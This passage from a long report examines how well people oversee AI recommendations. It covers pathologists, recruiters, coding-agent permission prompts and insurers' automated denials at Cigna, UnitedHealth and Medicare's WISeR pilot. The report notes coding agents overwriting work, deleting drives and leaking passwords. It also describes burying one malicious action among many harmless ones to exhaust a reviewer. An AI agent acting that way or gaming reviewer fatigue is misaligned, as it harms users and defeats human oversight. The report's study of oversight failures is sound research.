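The assistant helped most where students had to search many pages for a fact, since checking a highlighted passage is quicker than finding it. Keller's clinician would get less from such links, because a link can prove that a payment date appears on page 12 but not that physiotherapy notes are absent from all 40 pages. When the court's assistant can't find proof, it flags the case for a closer look, which protects the absent debtor, whereas Keller's agent recommends denying her the injection.

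Court staff might do better or worse than these students. They have often handled hundreds of cases, but they have four minutes for each instead of the students' ten, and they don't normally work from such an explicit checklist. The students who had no assistant also rejected far more cases than the court had, which left less room for the assistant to improve decisions. The answers counted as right came from a majority vote of three law student annotators, whose agreement was good but not perfect. Everyone used the tool for a few hours, so the experiment can't show whether people check less after months of mostly correct recommendations. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court.

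### Pathologists and a tumour estimate

AI recommendations can mislead experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. They judged 20 images without AI, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

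The AI was a real image-recognition model, and the researchers did not make up its mistakes. It was highly accurate on about half the images and clearly off on the rest. The researchers counted an estimate of the share of tumour cells as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum needed for a common kind of DNA test.

The AI's recommendations reduced the experts' typical error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But on the 25% question, the experts changed sides to agree with the AI 67 times, and 38 of those changes replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one, while 29 did the reverse.

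The paper's automation bias rate of 7% is those 38 harmful changes divided by all 560 assessments that the experts made with AI. In many of the 560, this error couldn't occur because the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. It would be more useful to know how often experts abandoned a correct first judgment after wrong advice, and that rate must be higher than 7%. If 150 of the assessments had combined a correct first judgment with wrong advice (an invented number), the rate would be 25%.

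Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate toward a number one has already seen. In their statistical model, an expert's earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 in her final answer, and the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44. An expert who first said 20% and then saw the AI's 40% would end up near 30%, on the other side of the threshold, without fully accepting the AI's answer. Giving an adviser half the weight can be sensible if the adviser is about as good as the expert, but the experts still shifted toward the AI's estimate, though less strongly, when it was worse than their own.

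Time pressure made participants rely more on the AI's estimate, raising the weight they gave it from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it. Harmful changes were equally common, with 19 among the 280 assessments in each condition. The errors in those cases averaged 28 points with the countdown and 19 without it, but with so few cases and such a wide spread, the difference could be chance.

Experts with more years in the job relied less on the AI, which protects them against its mistakes but also means they miss some of its good advice.

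Everyone worked alone first and with the AI second, and no group did the task twice without AI, which weakens all these results. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and some of the 38 harmful changes may be ordinary inconsistency. An expert who says 23% one week could easily say 27% two weeks later.

### Recruiters and bankers who ignored the AI

A much larger experiment found nearly the opposite problem. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023 for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Most of the team worked at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service.

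The researchers had 528 members of the public act as applicants. Each added up numbers for five minutes, as a proxy for job performance, and decided how much of a sum of money to return to a lender. The researchers trained models to predict the results from details such as age, education and income. The professionals then made 12 choices, each between two applicants, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

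About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Few of the professionals relied much on the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following the AI, but the professionals earned no more with it than without it.

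The professionals were no more likely to override the discriminatory generic AI than the fair one, so an auditor who looked only at override rates could mistake their behaviour for careful oversight. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With the fair AI they showed no such preference, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The generic AI also made them less likely to choose Italian applicants. Biased recommendations can therefore influence even people who disregard them nearly half the time, if their reasons for doing so are unrelated to the bias. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

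The professionals were probably less willing to follow the AI than they would be at an approval gate, because they had no way to check it. They saw six facts about each applicant and the AI's grades, and they could disagree with the AI, but they had no underlying file to consult, whereas Keller's clinician can open the fax.

Studies of judges and sentencing tools also find that people often disagree with algorithms. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, participants in one 2019 laboratory study changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another 2019 laboratory study, advice made people more accurate, but they still did much worse than the algorithm alone. Judges who received recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that rates defendants awaiting trial, followed them 70% of the time. These percentages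 don't measure how often people caught wrong recommendations.

### Gaps in hiring, benefits and insurance

Other recent work in these fields offers little evidence about wrong recommendations. *Better Together* (2025) describes two hiring experiments in which recruiters chose finalists using either CVs or reports from AI-conducted interviews. Finalists chosen with the AI reports passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than those chosen with CVs. The reports gave recruiters information that a CV lacks, but the result doesn't show what recruiters did when a report was misleading.

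*Due Process on Hold* (2026) mentions a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped public benefits caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbot's answers were accurate.

Researchers sometimes have to assume how well human review works. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system that flags possible mistakes in food benefit cases, and assumes that a reviewer who spends five minutes on a flag will correct a real error 80% of the time. Even if someone confirmed that number, it wouldn't measure how often a reviewer at an approval gate catches the AI's mistakes, because a reviewer who corrects a flagged error is agreeing with the AI, while Keller's clinician has to disagree with it.

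A search of preprints posted since January 2025 found no trial with insurance reviewers and no newer trial with loan officers. Medical or insurance journals may have published one, and insurers may have run their own without publishing the results. Until a trial is published, any estimate of how often clinicians who sign insurance denials catch the AI's errors is a guess based on studies of other professions.

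### Combining the experiments

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. AI agents update the meta-analysis by searching for new papers, deciding which ones qualify and extracting the numbers. The figures here come from the October 26, 2026 run.

People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people working alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outperform about 70% of people without it. But in the 171 results from experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

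The same three researchers found this pattern in 2024, when they analysed 370 results by hand. Most of those studies used older kinds of AI. People and AI together beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 short of whichever of the two did better alone. The two analyses share almost no studies, so the pattern doesn't depend on one generation of AI.

When decisions have a right answer and the AI is the better performer, a shortfall in accuracy means that the person reversed more right recommendations than wrong ones. The gate may still be worthwhile, because the two kinds of error have different costs. Suppose a clinician catches six of the ten wrong denials but reverses seven of the 90 sound ones, so the number of right decisions falls from 90 to 89. With the invented costs used earlier, she still prevents $14,400 of loss to patients, while her time, the delay and her mistakes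 cost $11,000.

People gained more from AI when it was better at the task than they were, when the two divided the work into separate parts, and when the AI explained its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory because these features tend to occur together. An insurer therefore shouldn't assume that adding explanations would help its clinicians catch more wrong denials, since explanations could instead make those denials more convincing.

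The averages need some caution. They mix speed, accuracy and creative quality, and more than 90% of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Smaller experiments reported larger benefits from AI, which can be a sign that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. Removing outlying experiments shrank the shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20. Comparing the combination with the better performer is also a hard test, because the better performer is chosen after the scores are known, which favours whichever side was lucky. The AI agents may also have misread some papers; the researchers checked 30 at each stage, which they call a sanity check. Above all, the analysis pools overall performance, so it can't be used to calculate a catch rate.

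### What is missing from the laboratory

People who know that researchers are studying their decisions may check more carefully than they normally would. But Rosbach and colleagues suggest that their pathologists may have taken less care than at work, because the task lacked clinical background information and other views of the slide, which made it less realistic.

Experiments also tend to use AI that is wrong unusually often. In *Adjust for Trust*, one AI was wrong 29% of the time and another 36%. Researchers have a practical reason for this, since nearly four in five participants would never see an error if only 2% of recommendations were wrong and each participant reviewed 12 cases. But finding frequent mistakes gives participants a reason to keep looking that a clinician lacks when the agent is nearly always right. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) cites research showing that people are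 more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare, and that tests with planted errors can overstate how many real errors reviewers would find. Catch rates from such experiments are therefore probably higher than they would be in a queue where few denials are wrong.

The experiments also used a different mix of cases from the one Keller's clinician faces. Once the agent handles the approvals, every recommendation the clinician reviews is a refusal. The law students judged requirements that were mostly satisfied, and the recruiters chose between two applicants.

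No participant's career depended on the decisions they made in these experiments. The ten-second countdown hurried the pathologists, but they had no daily quota and no supervisor asking why they had overruled the AI. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the recruiters and bankers, Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions were right.

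## What happens when one person approves many agent actions

Most of the evidence on long runs of approvals comes from people who use coding agents. These agents may ask before they run a command, delete a file or install a program, and can make dozens of requests in one working session. The clinician at Keller's insurer is in a similar position if Keller's file is the 60th proposed denial she reviews that day.

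### Fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as requests pile up. It comes from volume and habit, unlike automation bias, which comes from trust in the source. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) treats the two as separate obstacles to oversight.

A clinician with automation bias might sign Keller's denial even if it were the first file of the morning, because she trusts the agent's finding of two weeks' treatment. A fatigued clinician would have opened the fax at nine o'clock, but at four she signs without opening it, and she would do the same if a colleague had drafted the denial. Halving the queue would mainly help the fatigued clinician. A warning that the agent misreads bad scans might help the clinician with automation bias, but it wouldn't reduce fatigue.

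After approving thirty sound denials in a row, a clinician has both a habit of signing and a reason to trust the agent, and the two are hard to separate in practice. "Fatigue" can mean either tiredness that a night's sleep may cure or a habit built up over months that sleep won't change.

### Catch rates as requests pile up

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct measurement of how reviewers behave after many approvals. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

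Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

That decline in the catch rate is consistent with approval fatigue, but even testers who had answered few requests approved about five in six dangerous commands. Shorter sessions might therefore have brought the catch rate back to only 17%. Anthropic also doesn't report whether the vendor randomized the position of the dangerous command. If the vendor didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

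Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, where a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and risky) decides instead of the user. The company reports the totals and the number of disagreements, and the other cells in this table are calculated from those figures.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

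The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or 5%. The classifier would have blocked most of the commands they caught. A person who reviews actions after an automatic check is useful only where the check fails, so the 5% matters more for an approval gate than the 13.6%.

Anthropic was promoting auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026. The testers also had none of their own work at stake. In a blog post, Willison (2026) agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks hidden in web pages and files.

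In its post on auto mode, Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests in ordinary use. A perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97% of the requests were harmless, so the figure alone isn't evidence of carelessness.

### A model of limited attention

If a reviewer scrutinizes each action less as requests increase, sending them more actions can let more errors through. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) works out when this happens. In the model, a program called a guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead automatically and the rest go to the reviewer, so lowering the threshold sends the reviewer more actions.

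The chance that the reviewer judges a dangerous action correctly depends on how many requests she has already handled:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is her load so far and C is her capacity, the number of requests she can handle before her attention declines. Each request beyond C lowers her reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum, r_min, of 20%. With a capacity of 25, she catches all dangerous actions up to the 25th request, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

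A dangerous action can therefore get through if the guard lets it run without requesting approval or if a tired reviewer approves it. With a lower threshold for requesting approval, the guard misses fewer dangerous actions but the reviewer misses more, because the extra requests leave her less attention for the dangerous ones.

Turan applied the model to 125 invented actions by a coding agent, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. A language model had scored the less obvious ones.

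| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send her | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A designer who ignored fatigue would conclude the opposite. Turan set the penalty for letting the worst actions run at 50 times the penalty for an unnecessary request. With a reviewer who never tires, the policy with the lowest penalty was to send her almost all of these actions.

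An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25 let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. With a guard that sent her 26% of routine actions, the attack did not succeed until there were about 100 harmless actions. An insurer could produce the same effect without an attacker by releasing a large batch of routine denials just before Keller's.

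Turan's simulation included no human reviewers, and its result that too much review does harm follows from the assumption that attention falls in this way. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a study that fits the curve to real reviewers. The labels that define a dangerous action are also one author's judgments, and three reviewers simulated by a language model agreed only moderately about which actions were risky.

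### A thousand claims at three levels of review

A hypothetical insurer's agent makes recommendations on 1,000 claims, and 100 of the recommendations are wrong. A program ranks the claims by risk. The riskiest 200 contain 60 of the errors, the next 300 contain 30, and the last 500 contain 10. Any recommendation that the insurer doesn't send to its one clinician for review takes effect automatically.

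The clinician works more slowly than someone approving commands, so she has to stay attentive for more cases. Suppose she catches every error in her first 200 claims. After that, her catch rate falls by 0.2 percentage points per claim until it reaches 20% at the 600th. The claims arrive in random order.

| Claims sent to her | Errors among them | Errors she catches | Errors she misses | Errors never sent | Errors that take effect |
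|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 500 | 90 | 74 | 16 | 10 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 52 | 48 | 0 | 48 |

Her average catch rate falls from 82% at 500 claims to 52% at 1,000. The last 500 claims add only ten errors to her queue, but they make her miss 32 more. Reviewing every claim is worse than reviewing only the riskiest fifth.

The order of the claims matters a great deal. If the clinician reviewed the riskiest claims first, she wouldn't already be tired from reviewing low-risk ones. Reviewing all 1,000 would then let only 17 errors through, the best result of the three levels. This works only if the claims can wait to be sorted and the ranking is accurate. In Keller's case, a program might well rank the denial as low-risk because two weeks is so clearly less than four.

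Where the law requires a person to review every denial, the insurer can't leave denials out of the queue, but it can divide them among more people. If five clinicians review 200 claims each, they would catch all 100 errors, according to the formula. If the law requires a signature on every denial but doesn't limit the number per clinician, the insurer can still give one clinician the caseload in the bottom row of the table.

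All of this assumes that the clinician reviews well when she is fresh. If she instead caught 17% of errors at the start and 5% by the 600th claim (rates taken from Anthropic's testers), the three levels would let through 90, 87 and 90 errors. Queue size would hardly matter, and the insurer would first have to find out why she misses so many errors even when fresh.

### When users write their own rules

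One way to reduce approval requests is to let people decide in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 American adults who didn't work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant that proposed 18 actions over the same simulated day. Eleven were needed to do what the user had asked, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

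One group approved or rejected every action. For another, a model allowed eight actions it judged to fit the request and passed the other ten, including all seven out-of-scope ones, to the participant. Participants in the policy group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

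| Group | Participants | Requests per person | Out-of-scope actions that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 96 of 238 (40%) |
| Model screens first | 44 | 10.0 | 142 of 308 (46%) |
| User-written rules | 35 | 10.9 | 148 of 245 (60%) |

The users who set their own rules were the least protected. In their group, 148 out-of-scope actions went ahead, of which users approved 133 and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they usually approved the action. Even for private data, where "never" would have blocked only out-of-scope actions, 23 of the 35 users chose "ask".

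Approval fatigue doesn't explain this result well, because the participants who answered the most requests blocked the most out-of-scope actions, and the whole study took about 11 minutes. Having written rules may have made people feel the assistant was already under control, but Yan didn't ask them why they approved. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

Selection explains part of the gap in how people answered requests. Users who chose "never" for a category got no requests about it, so the people still answering were more permissive. That could inflate the policy group's 67% approval rate for requests, compared with 40% among people who reviewed every action by hand. Selection can't explain the 60% in the table, because that figure counts all 35 participants and every out-of-scope action.

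Some of the 133 approvals may not have been mistakes. When the assistant asked 31 policy participants whether it could phone the airport to confirm the flight, all of them said yes, and they may have welcomed the offer. By a stricter measure, participants approved 24 of the 56 requests to do something they had earlier said the assistant should never do. However, no real money or messages were at stake, so approving a request had no real consequences.

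Another weakness of the comparison is that Yan added participants to the policy group after random assignment had ended. Among participants from the randomised phase alone, the gap between the policy group and the group that approved everything was slightly larger, but only 16 of these participants had written rules. The difference between the policy group and the model-screened group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

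An insurer that requires its agent to ask a clinician about every denial has made the same choice as most of Yan's participants. The rule ensures that someone answers each time, but that person must still decide every case. A rule that barred the agent from proposing a denial while any page was unreadable would have settled Keller's case before it reached the queue.

### What software practitioners report

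People who use coding agents at work describe fatigue and ways of coping with it. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission requests.

| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| They check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely | 76.6% |
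| They check unexpected requests more closely | 63.6% |
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |

One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but then kept getting similar requests and said, "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. A third stopped reading when a deadline was three hours away. Similar requests, interruptions and deadlines all lowered attention, but only the similar requests did so through habit.

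These are volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, and people may not notice their attention slipping. Salerno and colleagues think the share who became less careful is probably higher than the one-third who admitted it. They also warn toolmakers against treating repeated approvals as a preference. An insurer should be similarly careful about training its agent on what clinicians sign, because if clinicians sign some denials out of habit, the agent will learn to treat those denials as correct.

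In many reports of damage by agents, users had stopped reviewing actions altogether. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, for example by overwriting work, deleting whole drives or leaking passwords. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, often by switching on a setting called "YOLO mode". In 31, the approval request contained too little information for the user to decide. A few reports involved both.

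In the 80 cases, users had turned the approval requests off, which Zhong and colleagues blame on the hundreds of requests that a session can bring. Turan models a different effect of too many requests, in which people become worse at answering them.

An alert reviewer would also have failed on the 31 uninformative requests. Approving a request to run a script called setup.py permits whatever the script contains, even though the request looks routine. A summary that reads "two weeks found, four required" has the same fault, because even a rested clinician could not tell from it that the agent had missed a page.

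The 105 cases can't be turned into a failure rate because people who reject a harmful command in time have no reason to post about it, and nobody knows how many harmless sessions ran in the same period. The collection also includes 83 reports of weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm.

### Whether experienced users look in the right places

A more favourable explanation for why people manually approve fewer actions as they gain experience is that they may have learned which ones need attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues this from records of Claude Code use. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until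 it stops or the user stops it.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift in how users oversee agents as they gain experience, from checking each step beforehand to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The company argues that people can oversee agents effectively without approving every action, as long as they are in a position to intervene when it matters.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it seems. Beginners can reject a proposed command, which doesn't count as an interruption, while experienced users who have turned approvals off can object only by interrupting. Some of the increase may therefore be objections that a beginner would have made by rejecting the command. A fair comparison would add rejections and interruptions together for each group, but Anthropic doesn't report that total. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development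 but barely exist anywhere else* summarized the same figures by saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

A user who interrupts an agent may have changed her mind about the design or remembered a missing instruction, so an interruption doesn't show that she stopped the right action. Anthropic's figures from other companies' agents don't clearly show attention moving to the harder work. People were involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. That is reasonable, but it means that workload may determine where people look.

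Other findings fit the favourable explanation better. In the August post, Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they don't approve everything. A plan is also easier to judge than a shell command, and it comes at a natural pause. But users may reject a plan because they want a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure what share of bad plans they catch. The survey by Salerno and colleagues also fits the favourable explanation, because three-quarters of respondents said they look harder at risky requests.

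The experiment with 1,053 testers comes closest to directly testing the favourable explanation, that people skim harmless requests and save their attention for dangerous ones. The result counts against it, since six in seven testers approved a clearly dangerous command. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic doesn't break down the results by experience with coding agents. Settling the question would require comparing the catch rates of new and experienced users on their own work. So far, the evidence shows that experienced users still intervene, but nobody has shown that they catch more of the errors that matter.

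### From coding agents to claims review

None of these studies tested claims reviewers. Most looked at people supervising their own coding agents, while Keller's clinician is professionally trained, is employed to review, and makes decisions about someone else. These differences don't all affect review in the same direction.

Her training should help, because she knows what physiotherapy notes look like and why they matter, while Yan's participants had no special knowledge of the assistant's work. But it can't help if she doesn't open the page, and the pathologists described earlier shifted towards bad AI estimates despite long experience.

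Each approval request interrupts a programmer's other work, and much of the irritation that practitioners describe comes from that. Reviewing is the clinician's job, so she has nothing more important to get back to. But if her employer sets a quota, every file she reads carefully delays the next.

A programmer who approves a bad command may lose her own files, so she has a strong reason to check it. The clinician loses nothing directly if she signs Keller's denial, though she may feel a professional duty to the patient and could face discipline. The paid testers and Yan's participants also had little at stake, so in that one respect they resemble the clinician more closely than a programmer at work does.

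The amount of work per decision differs too. A command takes seconds to read, while Keller's file has 40 pages. An insurer therefore can't use the drop from 17% to 5% to estimate how many denials a clinician like Turan can handle in a day. She may tire after fewer files, or the variety of the medical records may keep her alert for longer. The insurer would have to measure her capacity separately, on her own work.

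Even if experienced programmers monitor agents well, their method doesn't transfer easily to decisions like denials. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions it examined on its public platform were irreversible, so someone who steps in late can often repair the damage. If a clinician let denials go out and stepped in only when something looked wrong, Keller would already have received her denial letter.

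The clinician also can't turn off the approval requests. The software records when a programmer turns them off, so Anthropic could count those sessions. A clinician who has stopped reading must still sign, so her insurer has no similar record to count.

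## What the records of deployed review show

Insurers' software can record how quickly reviewers sign, even when it can't record whether they read what they're signing. Reporters and a Senate subcommittee have obtained internal records from several American insurers, and a lawsuit has led CMS to release about 1,000 pages on WISeR, its Medicare pilot. The records show how fast some reviewers worked, how often they denied care and what their managers expected, but not what share of wrong recommendations the reviewers caught.

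### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum on a system at the insurer Cigna called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was one for which Cigna would cover the treatment. Claims that failed this check went in batches to a company doctor, who denied them on medical grounds. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told the reporters. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

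Denying 300,000 claims at an average of 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours, compared with 50,000 hours at ten minutes each. The doctors could have reviewed only a few claims carefully, because spending two minutes on just one in every hundred would bring the average to 1.2 seconds even if the rest took no time.

Cigna disputed the report, saying that PxDx was simple sorting technology and not AI, that it sped up payment for routine tests and procedures, and that nobody lost care because the review came after treatment. A denial did not take away the treatment, but it could leave the patient with the bill.

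If the documents are accurate, doctors signed the denials without meaningfully reviewing them. The documents don't show how many of the denials were wrong, since a mismatch between treatment and diagnosis can be a sound reason not to pay. When a doctor spends 1.2 seconds on a claim, the accuracy of the decision depends on the list of codes.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed parts of the case but let others go ahead, including the argument that the patients' plans promised a decision by a medical director and that PxDx didn't provide one. At that stage, the judge was deciding only whether the alleged conduct would break the law if it had occurred.

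### Keeping to the prediction at UnitedHealth

Cigna's doctors reportedly had no time to disagree with the software. At UnitedHealth, the allegation is that disagreeing could cost staff their jobs.

nH Predict, a program from the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how many days a patient will need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In November 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT reported that managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average over a caseload, staff could allow one patient extra days, but only by finding another who could leave early.

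The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth the same month. They claim that the company used the predictions to override doctors' judgment and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the predictions. *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (Howie, 2026) reports a further allegation that some patients died before UnitedHealth made final decisions on their appeals. The families also claim that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time, but they base this on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, which isn't an error rate for all denials.

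UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that physicians, not the tool, make coverage decisions using Medicare's criteria. Both accounts could be true, because a physician may sign every decision to stop paying while staff with a target to meet choose which cases reach her and when. Her independent judgment wouldn't help a patient whose family had already agreed to an early discharge.

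In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law displaces them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. UnitedHealth had told members in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the court could consider whether the company had kept that promise without having to rule on Medicare's standards. The judge didn't decide whether staff were held to the predictions.

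In October 2024, the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report on the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. The report found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for prior authorization requests for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of the process. UnitedHealth said the report mischaracterised its practices.

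The timing doesn't prove that automation caused the rise, because the mix of requests and the company's policies could have changed too. The rates also don't show whether the additional denials were wrong. Still, the staff were worried enough to recommend that CMS prevent predictive technology from unduly influencing reviewers. Several states passed laws on human review over the following two years.

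### Who decides in the Medicare pilot

WISeR provides newer evidence. Everyone involved agrees that a clinician must take part in each refusal, but they describe the clinician's role differently.

CMS says on its website that licensed clinicians "determine" all recommendations for non-payment, according to *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring. In CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the clinician reviews each refusal "to confirm" that the request fails Medicare's criteria. *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026), a legal summary in National Law Review, calls the clinician's review a second opinion on denials based on AI. Automation bias is a greater risk when clinicians confirm refusals than when they determine outcomes, because they start with someone else's answer when they could have started with the patient's file.

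Some contractors say their software never proposes a refusal. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* quotes Cohere Health, which runs the pilot in Texas, as saying its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals". The chief executive of Humata Health, the contractor in Oklahoma, told Think Global Health that the company approves 88% of requests immediately. He said a physician and a nurse review the other 12% and approve many of them, but he didn't say how many.

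An engineer at one of the contractors, speaking anonymously, told Think Global Health that CMS employees make the final decisions and that the AI performs much like the text-analysis software insurers have used for decades. His first claim conflicts with CMS's statement that the reviewing clinicians work for the contractors. If he is right about the software, the pilot may be a weaker test of AI recommendations than its publicity suggests.

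### What a refusal earns

The contractors earn nothing for approving a request. For a refusal, CMS calculates their payment from the region's average Medicare spending on the service, applying a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for quality. The American Heart Association has put the contractors' share at 10–20% of the savings, according to Howie. The regional contractors that normally handle Medicare claims are instead reimbursed for the cost of their reviews (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*).

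CMS has tried to make wrong refusals unprofitable. A contractor gets no payment for a refusal that a doctor overturns by resubmitting the request or winning an appeal. It can earn only one payment per patient for each service, and it has to review every resubmission at its own expense. CMS argues that this rewards contractors for getting the first decision right.

Whether a contractor profits from wrong refusals depends on how many doctors persist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that refusing Keller's injection earns the contractor $150 and reviewing a resubmission costs it $40. If doctors overturn 60% of wrong refusals, the contractor loses $40 on each of those and keeps $150 on each of the rest, for an average gain of $36 per wrong refusal. It loses money on wrong refusals overall only if doctors overturn more than about 79% of them.

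CMS's audits are meant to close this gap by lowering the pay of inaccurate contractors. But a low quality score reduces payments by only 5–10%, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS and published in September (EFF, 2026). After a 10% cut, a contractor would still earn more if it had increased its paid refusals by more than about 11%. CMS can also withhold all payment or remove a contractor from the pilot, which is a much stronger threat if the contractor believes CMS would do it.

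The contract gives the company a motive to deny requests, but the clinician signs the denials. CMS's published rules don't specify how the companies pay her, how many files she must finish, or what happens if she approves more requests than her colleagues. A ban like Nebraska's on rewarding individual reviewers for denials wouldn't change the company's own fee, and the company could still affect her decisions by hiring too few clinicians.

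Since July 2026, CMS has also been introducing an exemption for doctors whose requests are nearly always approved. National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026) reports that the exemption starts in Washington state, with a threshold of 90% approval on at least ten requests. It saves these doctors some paperwork and takes many sound requests out of the contractors' queues, so a higher share of the requests reviewers see will deserve refusal. A wrong refusal could do further harm by keeping a doctor below 90%, and her patients under review.

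### Two readings of the Texas figures

Washington Post Intelligence, a research service of the newspaper, reported in early 2026 that about 62% of requests in Texas were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review. These figures are now the most quoted evidence about human review in the pilot, but they can be interpreted in two ways.

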